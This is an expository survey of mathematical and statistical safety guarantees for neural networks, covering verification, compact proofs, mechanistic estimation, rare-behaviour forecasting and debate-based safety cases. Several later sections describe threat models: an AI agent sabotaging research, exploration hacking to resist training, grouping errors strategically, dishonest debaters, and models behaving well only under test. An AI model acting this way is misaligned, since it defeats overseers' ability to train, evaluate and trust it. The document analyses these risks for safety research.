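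The simplest such set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Boxes take little computation, but they ignore that neurons depend on the same inputs. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet the box allows anything from −2 to 2. This looseness grows exponentially with depth. In a ReLU network with suitably scaled random weights and a width of 256, each layer after the first multiplies this looseness by about nine for a very small input region. After ten layers, the box is about 400 million times wider than it needs to be.

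Better verifiers track how neurons' values depend on each other. One option is to use a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre plus a list of directions, each scaled by any amount between −1 and 1. Another is to bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input. In both cases, x − x correctly cancels to 0.

These methods are exact for linear steps and for any ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region. They must approximate other ReLUs. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above its output is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0 instead of 0. The verifier can remove this error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, but 50 such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

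In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verifiers performed on networks with 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest network is an image classifier, and in some of its tasks, only one pixel changes. The benchmark's vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because transformers are much harder to verify.

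The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One benchmark uses image networks that were trained specifically to make verification easier. Its designer ran the competition's winning program, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change to the image alters the label.

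| CIFAR-10 network | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

In the first two rows, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy. But if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one. So these results don't establish which network is more robust.

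Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Many verifiers model the network as using exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

Each of these robustness proofs covers infinitely many inputs, but those inputs all lie close to one example. Even proofs this limited are difficult for language models. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify memory as a practical limit, since standard implementations must fit all their matrices on one graphics processor. To get around this, they adapt methods for splitting large training runs across several processors.

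In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier work had found to attend to repeated names. On 60 test sentences, they tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same if every coordinate of the token vectors could change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for one head on all 60 sentences, but for the other on only one sentence. When they allowed changes of up to 0.002, the proof failed for both heads on every sentence.

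By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.002 is only about 7% of what is needed to swap one token for another, so the certified regions contain no other sentence. Results for deeper layers are not strictly proven, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and bounded how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar stand-in for part of a layer, could depart from the model. They studied five language models with up to about two billion parameters. Verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, on a region built from activations observed at that layer. They did not prove that the activations from every possible rewording stay inside that region.

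For GPT-2, the certified error grew in later layers. The largest error the researchers found by attacking the stand-ins also grew, so looseness in the verifier doesn't explain the trend. Training one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the input was reworded.

### Proofs built from an explanation

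Verification of this kind doesn't require understanding how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an understanding to write shorter proofs that cover every input. They trained 151 transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, a width of 32 and no ReLU layer. The transformers average 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

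The head attends more to larger integers and copies what it attends to. Raising an integer by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three are 45s, the 50 gets more than 99%.

Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the weights that produces a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and compared 102 strategies. Three of them show the main idea:

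- The brute-force proof runs the model on every input.
- The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct integers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller integers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. If the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it must be right on the input itself.
- Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three integers. They treat all integers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about them, which works because the head pays them little attention.

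The next table gives average bounds over the 151 models. The paper rounds the operation counts to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2.1 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores approximated | 4.2 million | 67.5% |

The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points of accuracy and is about four million times shorter than brute force. With all constants set to 1, the asymptotic formulas for the two proofs give a ratio of only about 33,000, so the hidden constants make the cubic proof's advantage in length larger than the formulas suggest.

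The proof in the last row approximates the table of attention scores by its strongest components instead of multiplying it out. This takes less computation asymptotically, but at this size it doubles the total computation and gives a slightly worse bound.

The averaging step in the sub-cubic proof doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof depends on the smallest value of f + g, where f = −y, g = y, and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising f and g separately gives −10, because f is smallest at y = 10 and g is smallest at y = 0. In the real proof, g also depends slightly on another variable. Moving g's average over that variable into f removes most of the mismatch.

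The main obstacle is a large number of small errors with no known pattern. One component, about 600 times stronger than the next, accounts for almost all of the table of attention scores. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

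A thousand errors of ±0.01 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, tight bounds would be harder to prove for deeper networks.

Compact proofs cover the average over a stated distribution, here all sequences of four integers with equal probability. The method is far from being applicable to language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, and describes the method as a useful test of explanations because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The bound that Yip and colleagues derived for modular addition was far from tight, as were the bounds from the shorter proofs here.

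### Estimates that are argued for but not proved

If worst-case assumptions about small errors ruin a proof, one alternative is to assume that the errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The result is an estimate, which can be wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on this approach, calls such an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's weights without running the network on sample inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the organisation made outperforming random sampling its main goal. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some mechanistic method can always estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling for the same amount of computation. The method may need extra information, such as how the network was trained.

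Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for untrained ReLU networks. Given a network's weights, their method estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs:

1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs.
2. At each matrix multiplication, update both exactly.
3. At each ReLU, treat every neuron's input as normally distributed and calculate the mean and covariance of the outputs. A neuron whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, for example, has an average output of 0.399.
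4. Repeat until the last layer.

The approximation in step 3 improves with width, since each neuron adds up more terms. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² at width d in time of order d/ε², compared with d²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs and gives no constants.

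The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. The squared error of a version that tracks cumulants up to order K fell as 1/d^K once the networks were wide enough, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

Depth matters just as much. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/d)^K for L hidden layers of width d. For K = 4, the fastest version takes on the order of L²d⁴ operations, and sampling could run about L·d² samples with the same number. If all constants are 1, the fastest version's squared error should therefore be smaller than sampling's by a factor of d²/L⁵. The table compares this rough prediction with the results at width 256.

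| Hidden layers | Predicted advantage for K = 4 | Measured advantage of the fastest versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 10 to 100 |
| 8 | 2 | sampling wins at K = 4 |

The agreement is surprisingly good for a formula with made-up constants. If the formula continued to hold, a random network with 32 hidden layers would have to be about 5,800 neurons wide before the K = 4 version beat sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The practical advantage is smaller because, in the current implementation, a small share of the operations takes most of the running time.

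The method is most useful for rare events. Estimating a probability p from N samples gives a typical error of about √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that the average output was the probability of an unusually large value. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/N.

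All of this concerns random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and an adversary could choose weights to make its estimates wrong. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for such networks would need information about how the weights were produced. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until that estimate is acceptably small.

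The Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models, to see how far trained networks are from being understood in this way. The models have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far cheaper than sampling |
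| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these three models divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges and computes a different linear function in each. In four wedges, its answer is always correct. In the other two, it compares the numbers with weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only in a sliver where the numbers are almost equal. The sliver's angle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

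This approach fails for the 432-parameter model because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. They used the idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't explain most of the remaining neurons or account for the errors in their approximations.

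Sampling easily estimates the same model's accuracy. With 10,000 random lists, which a computer can process in well under a second, the standard error is only 0.2 percentage points. Even so, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this model. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk on these models, Hilton (2026) still described that target as surprisingly difficult.

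### What a clean test shows

Sampling also gives a guarantee with explicit constants for a network of any size. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs from some source, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After N tests with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

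| Tests | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0003% |

The rule applies to current language models because it requires only the ability to run the model and recognise a failure. It is the only method so far that covers an entire frontier model, but it needs a very large number of tests to rule out rare failures. After a million tests without a failure, the model could still fail 3,000 times in a billion uses. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

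The tests must also be independent and come from the same source as the inputs in real use. If 1,000 prompts are really 50 variations on each of 20 themes, and the model either passes or fails a whole theme, there are only 20 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 14% instead of 0.3%. The bound is of little use against an adversary who searches for bad inputs, since a model with a failure rate of one in a million still has inputs on which it fails.

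### Forecasting the worst query

A language model usually chooses its outputs at random, so a query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to get more information from each test. They measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. Even when every test passes, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the researchers can extrapolate the trend among the highest.

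The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a sample approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

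This means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 6.5% for a million. The forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the worst of 1,000 had been 10^(−4.5), the forecast for a million would be only 1.3%.

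Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing a specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

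| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold (1,000 tests) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of any harmful output (1,000 tests) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

These factors are converted from average errors in the logarithm, so some forecasts were much better and others much worse. For the worst query, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure rose to 86%.

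The direction of the errors matters for safety. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a separate test that used the method to choose between attack models, it tended to overestimate, and more so for longer-range forecasts.

That is what would happen if the real tail bent slightly downwards instead of following a straight line. For a normal distribution, a line that matches the tail at one in a thousand predicts that the one-in-a-million value lies 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, but it actually lies 4.8 above. The theorem guarantees a straight line only in the limit, and a test with 1,000 queries may not be close enough to that limit.

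The researchers also tried a more realistic measure, sampling many answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing such instructions would exceed one half. This measure requires hundreds of outputs for some queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability for each query more efficiently and uses the results in similar forecasts.

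Unlike the 3/N rule, these forecasts have no guaranteed confidence level. Developers can apply them to any language model they can sample repeatedly, but Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about a thousand times as many queries as were in the test, far fewer than the billions that a deployed model receives. They also assumed that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A user who adapts each attempt to the model's last answer draws from a different distribution, whose tail may have a different slope.

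## Which kinds of guarantee should a safety argument require?

Before deploying a model, a developer may have to turn proofs, estimates and test results into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers at the time could base this argument on tests showing that their models weren't capable of causing some severe harms. That argument fails once a model can cause them, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

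### Guarantees that hold with enough resources

In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team proposed building safety cases around what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity or good human data. The team thinks that tests on current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard. It would combine the proofs with experiments and with evidence that training converges.

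This use of "asymptotic" differs from its use in big-O notation, which describes rates of growth. The Institute's guarantees describe where a training process ends up, sometimes with an explicit error rate, but they don't specify how much training that takes.

The team's main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges a small part of the argument, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy. In the original version, however, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. For example, a debater might claim that the product of two huge primes is prime, then divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but to find the false claim, the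 honest one would have to factor the number, which no known method can do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that a prover divides its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further, and gains only by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each range a 1% chance of containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks, that estimate is probably wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little.

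The protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4.

### Where the debate argument needs numbers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Institute, sets out a safety case for an AI agent trained this way. The agent does AI research for its developer, and the main worry is that it might sabotage that research. The argument rests on four claims, and each requires a number that the sketch does not specify.

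| Claim | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium | how much either could still gain by changing strategy |
| Near equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | ε′, its error rate after training |
| The error rate stays low in use | ε, the highest rate it can drift to |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Z, the number of bad actions that harm requires |

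Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a formula for the two claims about equilibrium. If an argument has d levels of subclaims, at most a fraction 5δ of the answers are wrong when three quantities are each no larger than δ/ρ^(d+1): the most either debater could gain by changing strategy, the share of questions without a stable argument, and the share for which the system doesn't know the answers to the subclaims. The next table gives these limits for an error rate of 1% and ρ = 4, with payoffs between −1 and 1.

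| Levels of subclaims | Largest permitted gain | Questions that may lack a stable argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00003 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 | 0.0000000005 | 1 in 2.1 billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether training has succeeded by measuring the prover's average payoff. With ten levels, if payoffs vary by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ debates to measure the average precisely enough to check the guarantee's conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so debate might work well with much larger gaps, but developers would then need some other reason to believe that it had worked.

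The theorem's advantage also appears only for enormous arguments. An older protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which has about q^d parts if each claim has q subclaims and the argument is d levels deep. The new protocol needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d³·ρ^(2d+2)/δ² calls to the debaters, where n is the input length and δ is the permitted error rate. If q is 10, ρ is 2, n is 1,000, δ is 1% and the unstated constant is 1, the new protocol takes less work only once the full argument has about 10⁶² parts. Much of this work comes from keeping a separate probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims, so a better estimation method might reduce it considerably.

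No theorem gives the amount of training needed to reach equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues point out that a simpler kind of game can be solved in linear time, but they list "bad constants or exponents" among the ways their argument could fail. They are more worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Rewards would then level off, as they do at equilibrium, even though the model hadn't tried better strategies. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

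One proposal for limiting drift is to keep training the agent while it is in use. Let D be the most damage one action can do, k the number of actions between updates, T the total number of actions and ε′ the error rate. The bound on total damage is then of order D·k·√T + D·ε′·T. If the developer updates the agent every 100 actions and the constant is 1, this bound is vacuous until the agent has taken more than 10,000 actions, because before then it exceeds the damage from taking the worst possible action every time. After a million actions, the first term still allows an average of 10% of the worst possible damage per action. With an error rate of 0.1%, the second term adds only 0.1%.

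### When a model chooses where to fail

We can know a model's error rate without knowing where its errors will fall. Learning theory normally treats errors as random, but UK AISI's alignment team warns that a sufficiently advanced model could control them strategically.

Suppose a model takes a million actions, split into 1,000 separate runs of 1,000 actions each. With an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about 1,000 errors in total. Suppose also that sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run.

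| How the errors fall | Runs with at least ten errors |
|---|---|
| Independently, at random | almost certainly none (a 1 in 9,300 chance of any) |
| One in each run | none |
| Grouped by the model | up to 100 |

All three cases have the same error rate, so a test that measures only this rate cannot distinguish them. If three bad actions were enough for sabotage, random errors would produce about 80 runs with at least three, and a model that grouped its errors could produce 333. To rule out sabotage from the error rate alone, the developer would need fewer than ten errors in the million actions, a rate below 0.001%. A limit on the errors in each run would also work, but that is a stronger kind of guarantee than a limit on the average.

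Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and try to make Z large instead. Their agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre so the agent can't build on errors from earlier runs. Before anyone uses the paper, a separately trained version of the model must approve it in several debates.

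Repeated checks help only if they fail independently. If each debate has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw, five independent debates will all miss it one time in 100,000. But if the checker can't detect that type of flaw, five debates are no better than one. The same problem arises when developers combine different safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compared how alignment methods can fail and found that all but one were vulnerable if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

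If a single error can cause a disaster, Z is 1 and the debate argument fails, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1%, the error rate would have to be below one in 100 million. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes a similar point about scale and adds that one failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves or interact. Großmann concludes that no one-time certificate can settle whether AI is safe and that society must keep monitoring its effects. These concerns are a reason to state how many actions a guarantee covers and when it expires, but a guarantee for a limited deployment can still have value.

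### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for more than the Institute's team does. They require a verifier to show that an AI system meets a safety specification in a world model. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable.

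Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. A method at level 6 or 7 would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 also requires a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time, and level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI allows asymptotic guarantees, but they say that strong guarantees require at least level 8.

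The difference between levels 7 and 8 can be very large in practice. A program that tries random settings of 100 on-off switches will eventually try every combination, but after 10¹⁵ attempts it has tried fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of them. Without a coverage figure, a user couldn't tell this search from one that was nearly finished.

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proofs will apply only to simplified descriptions of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort studying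 the specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be safe to rely on without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. To prove that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but Ammann accepts such false alarms to get a sound guarantee. Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup if observations did not match the model.

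In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. But Ammann had excluded chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language, and had suggested uses such as managing electrical grids. Hatfield-Dodds also called the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration.

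A proven bound can also leave out the largest source of risk. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound on the probability of harm is then about 1%, and a tighter proof would barely change it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which agents learn world models with a measurable error. Measuring the error would help if the measurement still held in situations new to the agent.

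The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, Safeguarded AI, has since changed direction. Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which is run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because general AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). By May 2026, Ammann judged it less likely that countries would agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" (*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan). The programme now concentrates on tools for verifying software, hardware and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. It still aims for numerical guarantees, such as an upper limit on how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but now for systems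 that AI helps to build or control.

### Tests and the lessons of other industries

Developers can also rely mainly on experiments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether advanced models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. Such tests examine the deployed system itself, including any behaviour that a theory of training would miss. However, the results don't necessarily extend beyond the situations tested, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

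*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a principle from aerospace, that claims ruling out more severe outcomes should require more stringent evidence. Established industries attach numbers to this principle. For example, the engineering standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at its highest safety integrity level for continuously operating systems. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. They therefore have to rely on the system's design as well as on tests.

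In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. They say that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to identify hazards from the start, record what they did about each one, and state how much risk remains and who accepts it. Britain usually requires this remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

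The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism, since it runs from the design of the training game through deployment. But it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of such safety cases are qualitative, and that frontier AI has no established standards from which developers could derive precise requirements. They also doubt that formal methods can handle general-purpose neural networks, and expect many other quantitative methods to have difficulty too.

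Finite-size bounds are still mostly a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems that meet their specifications with a guaranteed probability among its priorities, but notes that the world models these systems need remain hard to build. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires a bound on the error rate and a calculation of how many bad actions that bound allows, but they leave both for future work. Without a standard that sets these figures, two developers could use the same theorem and choose very different tolerances.

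### What each kind of guarantee allows

The next table sorts the guarantees by what a safety argument can conclude from them.

| Guarantee | Example | What it justifies | What a safety argument must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only | enough data makes the nearest-neighbour rule optimal | expecting success eventually | the size at which the result is good enough |
| Rate | Õ(√m) neurons for m features | comparing how methods scale | constants, logarithms and a starting size |
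| Explicit constants | the bit-counting limit on one attention layer | a figure for any network that meets the assumptions | evidence that this network meets them, and a check that the figure isn't vacuous |
| Certificate for given weights | a robustness proof or a compact proof | a conclusion about this network on the stated inputs | evidence that real inputs are among them, and a link from outputs to harm |
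| Statistical bound | the 3/N rule for clean tests | a limit on the average failure rate, with stated confidence | evidence that tests resemble real use, and protection against chosen failures |
| Existence only | a hand-built transformer that computes parity | rejecting the claim that the task is impossible for the architecture | evidence about what training finds |

The table's rows aren't ranked. A certificate for a tiny region around one photograph may matter less to a safety argument than a statistical bound from a million realistic tests. An existence result can't support a safety argument alone, but it can refute one. If someone built a transformer that performed a dangerous calculation without showing it in its written reasoning, developers could no longer argue that the architecture makes this impossible. They would have to show that their trained model doesn't do it. Mechanistic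 estimates aren't in the table because they come without a guarantee. A safety argument that used one would need separate evidence of the estimate's accuracy.

A reader can find most of what a theorem leaves out by asking five questions before relying on it. The answers here are for the debate theorem.

1. **Which quantity grows?** The guarantee depends on training bringing the debaters closer to equilibrium. In use, the number of actions also grows, and a fixed error rate then allows more errors.
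2. **From what size does the result hold?** The theorem gives the permitted distance from equilibrium exactly. Nobody knows how much training is needed to get that close.
3. **Over which inputs?** It covers an average over a stated distribution of questions. All the errors could fall on the few questions that matter most.
4. **Does it apply to learned weights or merely possible ones?** It applies to any debaters close enough to equilibrium. Developers must show that the trained ones are.
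5. **Which measure of error does it use?** It limits the fraction of wrong answers. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, the argument needs the probability of at least one, which can be close to 100% even when the fraction is tiny. The reverse can also happen if errors are very rare but come in vast groups, as in the simulation of pairwise ANDs.
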